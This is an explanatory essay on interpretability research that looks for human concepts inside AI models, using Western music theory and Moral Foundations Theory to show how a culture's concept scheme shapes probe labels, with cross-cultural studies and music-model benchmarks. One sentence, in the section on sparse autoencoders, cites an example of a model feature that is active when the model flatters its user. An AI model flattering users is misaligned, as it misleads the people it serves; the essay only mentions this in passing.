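# Looking for human concepts inside AI models when the concepts come from one culture's theory

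## What it means to look for a human concept inside a model

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained AI models. Developers choose a neural network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers the network computes with, so nobody can tell from the design which distinctions the network has learned. One common way to find out is to start from a concept people already have, such as a part of speech, a type of chord or a kind of moral wrong, and look for something inside the network that corresponds to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this concept-based interpretability and contrasts it with reverse engineering, in which researchers first break the network into components and then try to work out what each one does.

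A researcher who starts from a concept has to take its definition from someone. Chord types come from Western music theory, and parts of speech come from a grammatical tradition. Each belongs to a concept scheme, which is the set of categories, definitions and relations that one tradition or theory uses to divide up a subject. Other schemes for the same subject usually exist, so a study of this kind leaves three questions open. The first is what finding the concept shows about the model. The second is whether a failed search means that the model lacks the concept or that the search was poor. The third is how to search, without the scheme's labels, for categories that the model has formed and that people may have no word for.

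### Activations and layers

Suppose a music model reads a passage and predicts what comes next, and a researcher wants to know whether it represents the major chord. In Western theory, a major chord has three notes: a root and the notes four and seven semitones above it. (A semitone is the step from one piano key to the next, black or white.) C, E and G make a C major chord. Lowering the middle note by one semitone makes the chord minor.

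The model cuts the passage into short pieces, or tokens, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer every layer adds something to the list it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, slightly simplified, as

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

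Attention carries information from one position in the passage to another. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information already at each position. The activation h is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer while it processes an input. It often has thousands of entries and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Single entries of the vector often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for directions in the space instead. This approach rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, that how far the activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that pushing the activation along it changes the model's behavior to match. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings,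 and they list counterexamples.

### Labels and probes

To search for the major chord, the researcher needs a labelling function, a rule that gives every input a value for the concept. The rule might assign 1 if the sounding notes, whatever their octave and order, are a root and the notes four and seven semitones above it, and 0 otherwise. Applying the rule to a thousand passages produces a thousand labels, which become the ground truth, the answers that count as correct. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a good labelling function can take a lot of human work and is possible only for concepts somebody has already defined precisely.

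The researcher then feeds the passages to the model, records the activations at some layer, and trains a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation while the model itself stays fixed. Writing x for the activation and y for the label, the usual linear probe is

P(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The vector w holds one weight per entry of x. The product w·x multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if the activation x is (1.5, 0.5, 3), w is (2, −1, 0) and b is −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of about 0.82 that the passage contains a major chord. Training adjusts w and b to make these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The trained w is a direction in activation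 space, which will matter for steering.

Researchers test the probe on passages it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of those passages that the probe labels correctly, and it depends on the mix of examples. If nine passages in ten contain no major chord, a probe that labels every passage negative is 90 percent accurate. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive example scores higher than every negative one.

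An AUC of 1 doesn't establish what a score measures. Klein (2026) argues this in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, and the argument also applies to chords. Suppose one score is T, which is 1 for a major chord and 0 for any other, and a second is T + 0.5N, where N is 1 if a piano plays the chord and 0 if a guitar does. The second score gives major chords 1 or 1.5 and all other chords 0 or 0.5, so both scores rank every major chord above every other chord. But only the second changes when the researcher keeps the chord and swaps the instrument. Klein recommends naming the likely nuisance variables, such as the instrument here, and testing them with edits that change nothing else.

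There is a further worry about the probe itself, since a flexible enough classifier can learn almost any labels. Barez and colleagues recommend the control task, a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real one. A small difference means that the score may reflect the probe's capacity more than anything in the model. (With text there is also the simpler comparison of a classifier that gets the words and no activations at all.)

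### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels for its training. It is a small network in two halves. The encoder E turns an activation h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder D has a dictionary with one direction for each entry of z; it scales each direction by its entry and adds them all up, to get back something close to h. Training minimizes, on average over a very large number of activations,

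‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h)

The reconstruction term, on the left, is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The sparsity term adds up the absolute sizes of the entries of z, and λ sets the weight of this term, so a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. The penalty uses sizes instead of the more obvious count of nonzero entries because a count gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

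Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. To learn what a feature responds to, a researcher typically collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. If they are all major chords, the researcher would naturally name the feature "major chord". That name is a human concept, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters may project their own understanding onto a model that works with unfamiliar concepts. Researchers add to the confusion by using "feature" both for the direction inside the model and for the thing in the world it responds to. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the direction and "content" for what it represents. Not every feature stands for a concept. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*,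 gives the example of a feature that is active when a model flatters its user. A model can flatter without having a concept of flattery, so the feature may mark only a disposition.

Probes and SAEs only read activations. Steering changes them. During a run, the researcher replaces h with

h + αv

where v is a direction and α a strength, and then watches the output. The direction can be a probe's w, an SAE feature, or the average activation for major chords minus the average for minor ones. If the passage so far is in C minor and the continuation turns to major once the researcher adds v, the direction has some causal influence on the model's choice of chord. It may not be the route the model normally takes, though. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector can act on several features at once, or get its effect through a pathway that the unaltered computation does not rely on.

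### Four claims that sound alike

"The model represents the major chord" can mean any of the following:

1. The concept is decodable: a probe can predict it from activations better than chance.
2. The concept is one of the units around which the model organizes its activations.
3. The model uses the concept, in that its output depends on the activations that carry it.
4. The model behaves competently with the concept: it continues, names or transposes major chords correctly over a wide range of cases.

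Decodability is the easiest to show, but a toy case shows how little it can establish. A layer's activation has twelve entries, one for each note of the octave, with a 1 for every note that sounds and a 0 for the rest. A probe has weight 1 on C, E and G and 0 elsewhere. A C major chord scores 3, and no other major or minor chord scores more than 2, so a cut-off at 2.5 picks out C major without error. Yet the layer has no unit for C major, only units for individual notes, which the probe combines into the chord.

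Suppose the researcher now looks for major chords on any root. Anyone who knows the notes can work out whether a chord is major or minor, but no linear probe can separate the two types completely. Every note belongs to exactly three major chords and three minor ones, so whatever the weights, the twelve major chords have the same average score as the twelve minor chords, and no cut-off can put all of one group above all of the other. A probe with a hidden layer could separate them. This is why *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats a linear probe's failure as evidence only about linear decodability. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish, for brains as well as machines, between carrying information and having it in a usable format, and they note that what counts as usable depends on assumptions about the decoder. Their example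 is the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need much more processing before a simple decoder could read it.

The claim about the model's own units is the hardest to make precise. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognize across contexts, and they allow that people may have no description for it. Researchers can look for such units with an SAE, but the features they find depend on the settings they chose. A small dictionary might contain one feature for major chords, while a larger one might contain twelve, one for each root. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition into units, and would judge a proposed one by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If they are right, a statement about the model's units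 is incomplete unless it specifies a method and a purpose.

To show that a model uses a concept, a researcher has to intervene in the model's processing, because a probe can also find leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes three tests. Weak decodability means that the probe works on new data of the same kind as its training data. Strong decodability means that the same probe, without retraining, also follows deliberate changes to the input. In the music case, its answer should flip when someone lowers the middle note. Steerability means that the model acts on the signal, which a researcher can test by adding w to the activation. A researcher can also remove whatever lies along w from the activation and see whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, the concept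 may still be in use, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Competence, or answering questions about a concept correctly, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to contain the concept or use it. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, points out that a model may answer wrongly because it lacks the concept or because the concept is present but fails to reach the output. Its remedy is to score a probe and the model's own answers on the same items. The benchmark treats the answers as the measure of whether the model uses the concept, which seems a little hasty. A music model might name the chords of a famous song correctly because the song was in its training data. Another might depend on the major–minor difference in every continuation it writes and still fail when asked to name a chord.

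### Where a tradition enters

Western music theory enters through the labelling function, starting with its list of labels, and not through the formulas. Under the rule above, C–E–G and E–G–C are the same chord because Western theory disregards which note is lowest, but a model might represent them differently. If the labels are major, minor, diminished and augmented, a probe can give only those answers, however the model sorts its inputs. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that researchers commonly take their concepts from Wikipedia's categories, existing classification datasets or human annotators, and note that a fixed list can miss new representations the model has learned.

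The examples also bring in the tradition, because someone has to choose their repertoire, instruments and tuning. A dataset that a computer generates from Western theory will have all three in a tidy Western form. The choice of negative examples matters just as much. A probe that separates major chords from single notes may detect only how many notes are sounding, whereas one that separates major from minor chords has to be sensitive to the middle note.

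Researchers must also decide what counts as an error. Chalmers observes that training a probe requires knowing the truth about the domain, which is feasible in an artificial world such as a board game and much harder in realistic cases. For chords, the truth depends on the labeling scheme. Arabic maqam music has intervals that fall between the Western minor and major thirds. Suppose a direction in the model responds to major chords and also to three-note groups with one of these in-between intervals at the bottom. The second kind of response is a false positive under Western labels and lowers the AUC, but it could be a correct detection under a scheme with a broader category.

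Baker and colleagues describe the same problem with a brain region that responds to faces and, say, equally to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information the region carries, its activity stands for "a face or something like one", and responding to an outlet is not a mistake. It becomes a mistake once a researcher decides that the region's task is to find faces. Baker and colleagues add that decoding alone cannot settle whether that was the right task.

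## Checking whether the concepts hold across human cultures

When a model's activations don't follow a concept scheme, a researcher can conclude that the model divides up the subject differently from people only if people themselves follow the scheme, including those outside the tradition that produced it. Psychologists have checked this for moral concerns and for some basic categories of Western music, with mixed results. Most of the moral evidence comes from questionnaires, so its reliability depends largely on whether the same question measures the same thing in different countries.

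### Measurement invariance

Suppose people rate from 1 to 5 how well a statement describes them. Psychologists usually model the rating as

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is the rating and ξ is the strength of the underlying trait, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ is how much the expected rating rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected rating when the trait level is zero, and ε is random error that averages zero. A statement has measurement invariance across groups if τ and λ are the same in all of them. Two people with the same trait level then have the same expected rating, even if they belong to different groups.

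Suppose a survey measures concern for purity by asking people how much they agree that the human body should be treated like a temple. In country A the comparison is a familiar religious phrase and people agree with it easily, while in country B it sounds odd. Let λ be 0.8 in both countries, let τ be 2 in A and 1 in B, and let the average trait level be 2 in both. The average rating is then 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 in A and 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 in B, a difference of one point even though the two countries care equally about purity. The average ratings can also match when the trait levels differ. For example, trait levels of 1.25 in A and 2.5 in B give an average rating of 3 in both.

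Researchers test for invariance in stages. Configural invariance means that the same statements group together in every population. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which researchers need before they compare how a trait relates to variables such as age or politics. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which they need before they compare averages. All of these tests require several statements per trait. Researchers can then infer that an intercept differs when a population rates one statement higher than its other ratings predict.

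The test has a blind spot, though. Suppose that in one population every intercept is higher by λc, where c is some constant. The expected rating is then

τ + λc + λξ = τ + λ(ξ + c)

which is exactly what a population with a trait level higher by c would produce. People who agree more readily with everything could pass every stage of the test and still end up with inflated scores.

### Moral foundations outside the United States

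Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) was meant to widen a psychology of morality that had dealt mainly with harm and fairness. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, and in 2004 proposed five "foundations" on which cultures build their moralities: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Although the theory is American, some of its material came from India, where Brahmins told researchers that a son does wrong if he eats meat or cuts his hair in the ten days after his father's death.

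The questionnaire that made the theory popular had a narrower base, because much of the data behind it came from visitors to an American website who answered in English. Jesse Graham and colleagues published the 30-item questionnaire in 2011. In one half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they judge right and wrong, and in the other half they agree or disagree with moral statements. In the United States, liberals scored slightly higher on care and fairness, and conservatives scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity. The theorists call care and fairness individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

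Later studies in several countries agreed that five factors described the answers better than one or two did, but according to Atari and colleagues the fit fell well short of the usual standards in all of them. A study of the 20-item short form in 27 countries did not find the invariance needed to compare them. In Iran the questionnaire failed even the configural stage, and researchers had trouble translating a statement that calls some acts wrong because they are "unnatural". By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), by Doğruyol and colleagues, used the short form in 30 societies and found support for at least five moral domains, although the loadings differed between WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and the rest. Unequal loadings rule out metric invariance, so even this more favorable result supports using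 the five categories but not comparing the scores.

Atari and colleagues, whose team includes Haidt and Graham, responded by building a new questionnaire. They wrote 116 statements, tested them on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and cut them to 50. Then 3,902 people in 19 other countries rated those 50, and the team kept 36, six for each of six foundations.

The sixth foundation came from splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. Critics had complained that MFT neglected equality, and others had argued that proportionality, or rewarding people according to what they contribute, is a separate concern. Suppose three people paint a house and one of them does half the work. Equal pay satisfies equality but violates proportionality, and a single fairness score doesn't show which of the two a respondent wants. In the 19 countries, the correlation between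 the two concerns averaged only 0.21. It was about zero in Belgium (−0.04) and moderate in the United Arab Emirates (0.47). This is good evidence that "fairness" had covered two concerns, but the new equality scale is narrow. Equality is defined to include equal treatment, yet all six statements on the scale are about dividing money, rewards or resources.

Part of the problem is translating the word "fair". The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that it has no exact equivalent in many languages, including other European ones, and that it expresses a norm particular to English-speaking culture. If she is right, a translator has to pick a word closer to "just", "equal" or "deserved", and each choice changes what respondents are asked. This problem affects one of the proportionality statements, which begins "In a fair society", but not a statement about equal incomes.

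Atari and colleagues tested whether the new scores are comparable across countries, using a method that tolerates deviations in up to a quarter of the parameters. The loadings hardly varied between countries. Among the intercepts, 5.3 percent deviated for care, 24.6 percent for loyalty, which only just passes, and 39.5 percent for purity, which fails. The statement about the body as a temple deviated most, and in Argentina all six purity intercepts deviated. This complicates the finding that purity was the foundation that varied most with a country's cultural distance from the United States. Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing countries on purity.

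The other foundations also seem to call for caution. Egypt had the highest average of the 19 countries on five of the six foundations, and Japan had the lowest on five of six. Egyptians may care more than Japanese people about most of the foundations, or they may just use the upper end of the scale more freely, which an invariance test can't detect.

The individualizing/binding grouping holds up less well across cultures than the foundations themselves. For each population, Atari and colleagues drew a network in which links show how strongly two foundations go together after controlling for the others, then ran an algorithm to find clusters. Their American comparison used 262,629 people's answers to the old questionnaire, and in it care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity the other. The new questionnaire gave a similar division in an American sample of 515, with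 proportionality on the binding side. But in 16 of the 19 other countries, the algorithm found only one cluster. Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States, while in Peru equality and purity formed a cluster of their own. Language alone doesn't explain this, since people in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa also answered in English and their networks had a single cluster. Each of the 19 countries had only about 205 respondents, so any single country's result could be wrong. Still, a language model that lacked the grouping would differ from Americans and a few other populations, but not clearly from people in general.

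### Rival accounts of morality

MFT assumes that morality has several sources, but the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that it has only one, the perception of harm. On their account, people condemn apparently harmless impure acts because they see a victim, such as the community or the soul of the person who commits the act. The old questionnaire includes the statement that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. Someone who agrees may have a concern that is independent of harm, as MFT predicts, or may not believe that such acts are harmless.

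Like Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation divides morality into several kinds, but its list is different. It derives moral rules from recurring problems of cooperation, and its seven kinds are helping family, being loyal to a group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. Repaying a favor counts as reciprocity in Curry's theory and would usually count as fairness in MFT. A ban on eating pork fits naturally under purity in MFT but has no obvious place on Curry's list. Two competent researchers using different theories could therefore label the same sentences and produce different ground truths.

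Atari and colleagues defend MFT mainly against theories that trace morality to a single source. They object that WEIRD researchers based these theories on WEIRD populations and gave no reason, apart from simplicity, why humans should have only one morality. They also point out that their networks varied across countries. Authority had the strongest links to the other foundations in 14 countries, loyalty in three, equality only in Belgium, and proportionality only in Morocco.

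The objection about origins also applies to much of MFT's own early data. A defender of the harm-based account could reply that we would expect a single cluster in 16 countries if one concern lay behind all the answers, although we would also expect it if people differ in how readily they agree with statements. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need to know whether people who condemn an impure act also see harm in it, and neither questionnaire measures this.

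### Consonance among the Tsimane'

In music, researchers can play people the sounds instead of relying on the wording of a statement. Western theory distinguishes consonant combinations of notes, such as C with G, from dissonant ones, such as C with F sharp. The frequencies of consonant notes tend to have simple ratios, such as 3:2 for G and C. Western listeners find consonant combinations pleasant and dissonant ones unpleasant, and many scientists have thought this preference is innate.

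*Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (McDermott, Schultz and colleagues, 2016) tested the preference for consonant chords with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Their music by all accounts has no harmony and no group performance. The researchers played chords over headphones to 64 Tsimane', 26 residents of a small Bolivian town, 24 residents of La Paz and 48 Americans, about half of them musicians. Everyone rated each sound on a four-point scale from dislike to like. The Americans strongly preferred the consonant chords, and the Bolivian town and city residents mildly preferred them. The Tsimane' rated both kinds equally pleasant.

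A flat result like this could also mean that the Tsimane' misunderstood the task or couldn't hear the difference. The researchers therefore included positive controls, where an effect should appear if the method works. The Tsimane' preferred laughs to gasps, as the other groups did. They also preferred smooth tones to rough ones, in which two close frequencies produce rapid beating in the same ear. In a second study, 49 Tsimane' judged whether they were hearing one sound or two when some of a tone's component frequencies were out of tune. They did worse than American musicians but far better than chance, and even those who did best had no preference for consonance. McDermott and colleagues also tested familiar material by layering recordings of Tsimane' songs into harmonies, and only the Americans preferred the consonant versions.

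Tsimane' listeners can hear the acoustic difference between consonance and dissonance, but they do not evaluate it as Western listeners do. Calling consonance "universal" or "cultural" fails to separate hearing the difference from evaluating it. A researcher looking for consonance in a music model would have to decide whether the labels stand for the acoustic difference or the Western evaluation of it.

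The preference for consonance may now be spreading. McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, surveyed 107 Tsimane' villagers about their schooling, travel, technology, trade and contact with church music, and split them at the median score. The 55 more globally integrated villagers had a small preference for consonant intervals (p = 0.03), and the researchers detected none in the other 52 (p = 0.32). However, the difference between the two halves was not significant (p = 0.31), which weakens the evidence that exposure matters. A role for exposure is more plausible given that the halves did differ clearly in their preference for single tones with harmonic frequencies (p = 0.0003), and that 26 Tsimane' who had moved to a town clearly preferred consonance.

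### The octave

The labeling rule for major chords ignored the octave of each note. Two notes are an octave apart if one has twice the frequency of the other. Western theory gives such notes the same name, and Western listeners tend to hear them as versions of the same note.

In *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing* (2019), Jacoby, Undurraga and colleagues asked people in four Tsimane' villages and in the United States to listen to two tones and sing them back. Many of the tones were far outside anyone's singing range, so participants had to shift them higher or lower. Americans tended to shift them by a whole number of octaves, and this tendency was stronger in musicians than in non-musicians. The researchers detected no such tendency in the Tsimane'.

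The Tsimane' did approximately preserve the ratio between the two tones. If someone hears 800 and then 900 hertz and starts singing at 160, keeping the ratio puts the second note at 180 hertz. Keeping the distance on the mel scale, which is based on where frequencies register in the inner ear, would put it at 217. The ratio rule fitted the singing best in the Tsimane' and in both American groups. This gives some cross-cultural support to defining a major chord by its intervals, but not to ignoring which octave its notes are in. The evidence against octave equivalence comes from singing, and people might hear two notes as alike without matching them with their voices. But among the Americans, those who matched octaves more in singing also tended to judge notes an octave apart as more similar, so singing and perception seem to be connected.

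Surveys of the world's music suggest the opposite. *The origins of music in auditory scene analysis*, a 2015 review, lists octave equivalence among the near-universal properties of musical pitch, along with scales that have a small number of pitches per octave and steps of more than one size. *Pitch chroma information is processed in addition to pitch height information* (2022) notes that the claim about octaves rests more on comparing musical traditions than on experiments. The two bodies of evidence may not conflict. Many traditions could favor the octave for a practical reason, such as the fact that halving a string produces one, even if some listeners don't hear notes an octave apart as the same.

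### Rhythm in 39 groups

Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) raise another doubt about such surveys in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*. Western-trained researchers did most of the annotating, and they may have heard other people's music in their own categories. Their own experiment supplies no categories. A participant taps along to a repeating two-second cycle of three randomly spaced clicks. The taps are never quite accurate, and the computer plays the tapped rhythm back as the next one to copy. After five rounds, the rhythm has drifted toward whatever patterns the person's perception or memory favors. If people favored no patterns, the final rhythms would be spread evenly.

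In all 39 groups, from 15 countries, the final rhythms clustered near ratios of small whole numbers. Every group had clusters at 1:1:1, which is three equal intervals, and at 1:1:2, which here is two half-second intervals followed by a full second. Other clusters varied by group. The 3:3:2 rhythm was strongest among musicians and dancers from African and Afro-diasporic traditions, and 2:2:3 was strongest among traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana, where local music uses it. Drummers in Mali had a cluster at 7:2:3, which a list of labels built from ratios of 1, 2 and 3 would have left out. They recognized it as the rhythm of a popular dance, the Maraka.

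This experiment is better evidence for a universal than the surveys are, because it could have turned out otherwise. The universal it supports is fairly abstract. People everywhere seem to sort rhythms into a few categories at simple ratios, but which categories matter depends on the music around them.

The rhythm study by Jacoby and colleagues also found that university students and online participants in different countries were more like one another, and more like Americans, than other groups from the same countries were. Atari and colleagues recruited their 19 national samples through an online panel company. If something similar is true of morality, these samples may make the countries look more alike than they are.

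### Grading a scheme before using it on a model

A scheme can hold up in one respect and fail in another, as consonance does, so it makes more sense to grade particular claims than the scheme as a whole. Before taking labels from it, a researcher could ask:

1. Whom does the scheme claim to describe? The factors of American trade-secret law only have to fit American legal practice. MFT makes a claim about humans in general and needs evidence to match.
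2. How different were the participants? Students from ten countries may provide less of a test than two groups that have had little contact.
3. Could the study have found other categories? The tapping experiment could. A questionnaire can show that its categories merge or fall apart, but it has no way to find a moral concern that none of its statements mention.
4. What exactly was stable? If the same categories recur, their labels are usable. Relations between the categories, such as the individualizing/binding grouping, need separate support, and comparing average scores requires equal loadings and intercepts.
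5. If a group appeared to lack the concept, did it respond as expected on positive controls?
6. Would a rival scheme label the same examples differently? If so, it is worth labeling them both ways before training any probe.

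## Building the test material: the case of Western music theory

To probe a music model for a theory's concepts, researchers need sounds labeled with those concepts. They can label existing recordings or generate new sounds. Generated sounds have reliable labels because the researchers decide what goes into each clip, but for the same reason the clips contain only things the theory has a name for.

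### What SynTheory contains

*Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynTheory, an early collection of this kind. It is modeled on ear training, in which music students learn to recognize one interval or chord at a time. In a song, a chord comes with a melody, a beat and a style, and a probe could use any of these to predict the chord. SynTheory therefore has a separate set of clips for each of seven concepts. The chord set has 13,248 clips, one for each combination of 12 roots, 4 chord types, 3 inversions and 92 instruments. Each clip repeats a single chord at 120 beats per minute.

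All the pitches come from twelve-tone equal temperament, the tuning of a modern piano, which divides the octave into twelve equal steps. Each note's label is one of twelve pitch classes, regardless of octave. The scales are the seven modes, which a pianist gets by playing the white keys from each of the seven starting notes. There are 19 chord progressions, ten in major and nine in minor. This material covers only part of even Western music theory. It has no harmonic minor scale, for example, and all four chord types have three notes.

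The instruments come from the 128 standard sounds of MIDI, a system for controlling electronic instruments. Wei and colleagues dropped sound effects, sounds that play several notes at once, and "highly articulate" sounds, whose pitch is unstable because of a built-in trait such as a pitch bend. Dropping these last sounds makes sense if the question is whether a note is C or C sharp, but it also removes pitch movement within a note, which some traditions treat as part of what the note is.

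Wei and colleagues call tempo a continuous concept and train a probe to predict the number of beats per minute. They call notes and intervals discrete and train probes to choose a label. Pitch is discrete here because the theory divides it into notes. Frequency itself is as continuous as speed, and a singer can hold any pitch between C and C sharp.

### What the probes found

Wei and colleagues probed OpenAI's music generator Jukebox and three sizes of Meta's music generator MusicGen. They fed in four-second clips and averaged the activations over time. They then trained a probe with a hidden layer of 512 units on each layer of each model, and reported the best layer. For comparison, they trained probes on standard audio measurements that involve no music model, such as the chromagram, which records how much energy a sound has in each of the twelve pitch classes.

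| Concept | Possible labels | Jukebox | MusicGen (small) | Audio measurements combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 12 | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.941 |
| Intervals | 12 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Scales | 7 | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.972 |
| Chords | 4 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Chord progressions | 19 | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.868 |
| Time signatures | 8 | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.833 |
| Tempo | a number | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.947 |
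| Average | | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.936 |

The figures are accuracies, except for tempo, which is scored by R², the share of the variation that the probe's predictions account for. All seven concepts can be decoded from both models. For notes, intervals, scales and chords, however, the plain audio measurements do about as well, and on average they beat the medium and large versions of MusicGen (0.914 and 0.929). A high score on these four concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model learned them in training. The evidence is stronger for chord progressions and time signatures, where Jukebox scores well above the audio measurements. Wei and colleagues conclude that the field needs harder tests, such as clips in which tempo and chord progression vary together.

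The chromagram alone reaches 0.994 on chords and 0.989 on scales. It resembles the toy layer with one entry per note of the octave, from which a probe with a hidden layer could tell major from minor. These scores are unsurprising because the clips and the chromagram divide the octave into the same twelve notes.

Researchers still use SynTheory's clips. In *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) used notes from three octaves to look for a helix in the activations of Jukebox and MusicGen. On a pitch helix, height rises with frequency, and each note lies directly above the same note an octave lower. The researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, fitted a helix and scored the fit by the inverse of the average squared error. In Jukebox, every instrument scored higher than random points (0.371), from 0.812 for the ocarina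 to 9.410 for the Hammond organ.

The threshold seems too easy to pass, though. Yagi and colleagues also tried 137 artificial sounds, and all of them passed, including some whose best fit came at the very first layer. The scores for these sounds suggest that much of the helix comes from the sounds themselves. A pure tone scored only 0.619, while the highest score, 7.744, came from a sound with components at ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times its basic frequency. Raising that sound by an octave gives components at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the original frequency, so four of the five coincide with the old ones, and the two sounds are already alike before they reach the model. The fitting procedure also allowed only cycles of 4 to 12 semitones, so it could not have found one longer than an octave. For a clean electric guitar, the helix turned twice per octave, which lines up C with F sharp, a match that Western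 note names wouldn't predict.

### An interval between two labels

Musicians measure small differences in pitch in cents. The distance from frequency f₁ to frequency f₂ is

cents = 1200 × log₂(f₂ / f₁)

so an octave is 1200 cents and an equal-tempered semitone is 100. A minor second is 100 cents and a major second is 200. Starting from 440 hertz, they lead to about 466 and 494 hertz. An interval of 150 cents leads to about 480 hertz and lies exactly midway between them.

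SynTheory's interval labels run from the minor second to the octave in steps of 100 cents. A probe for twelve labels gives each label k a score s(k) and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(12))]

The twelve probabilities always add up to one, so the probe cannot indicate that an interval is none of the twelve. Any label it gives a 150-cent interval will be wrong. It might split its probability equally between the minor and major second, but it could do the same for a noisy recording of an ordinary major second, and its training doesn't guarantee an equal split.

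This matters most if the model does have a category for the interval. Imagine two models whose activations have just two entries:

| Interval | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cents | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 150 cents | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 5) |
| 200 cents | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Model A places the middle interval on a line between its neighbors, and Model B places it far from both. If the training clips contain only whole semitones, the second entry is always zero and the probe learns nothing about it. The probe then gets a perfect score on both models, so the scores can't show that Model B has a thirteenth category.

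A fixed list of answers can also make a model look more capable than it is. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take in sound and answer in text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro named the pitch correctly in 7.1 percent of 42 recordings, but averaged 58.7 percent when given five options. Guessing accounts for some of the increase, since one option in five is correct, and the model may also have enough partial information to rule out some options. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus scored 90.5 percent without options, and its score hardly changed with them.

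PitchBench also includes slightly detuned notes and treats the nearest standard pitch as the correct answer. That is reasonable for a piano that has gone out of tune, but not for music from a tradition that uses the pitches between the piano's keys.

### What makam and raga define

Intervals of 150 cents are common in Arabic and Turkish music, whose melodic modes are called maqam and makam. In the usual quarter-tone notation, the mode rast has steps of 200, 150, 150, 200, 200, 150 and 150 cents. Its third and seventh notes, 350 and 1050 cents above the first, each fall midway between the Western minor and major versions. Three of SynTheory's seven modes, Ionian (the major scale), Mixolydian and Dorian, are therefore equally close to rast, each differing from it by 50 cents on those two notes. A probe with seven labels would have to assign rast only one, even though these three fit equally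 well.

A list of 24 pitch classes would fix this example but bring in another theory. *An Open Research Dataset of the 1932 Cairo Congress of Arab Music* (2025) traces the division of the octave into 24 equal steps to nineteenth-century theorists and reports that musicians and scholars have argued about tuning ever since. There is no single maqam system, and tunings vary by region. A probe's answer could therefore be marked wrong because the performer and the person who wrote the labels followed different versions of the same tradition.

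Tuning is only part of a mode. *MazzikaAI* (Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues, 2026) describes maqam and makam in terms of characteristic ornaments and resting tones as well as scales. Its system accompanies a live keyboard player by sending text prompts to Lyria RealTime, a Google music generator. The prompts for six maqamat included these features, and they significantly increased the share of quarter-tone pitches in the output without any change to the generator. So at least one current generator can produce pitches that a probe with twelve pitch labels would assign to neighboring notes.

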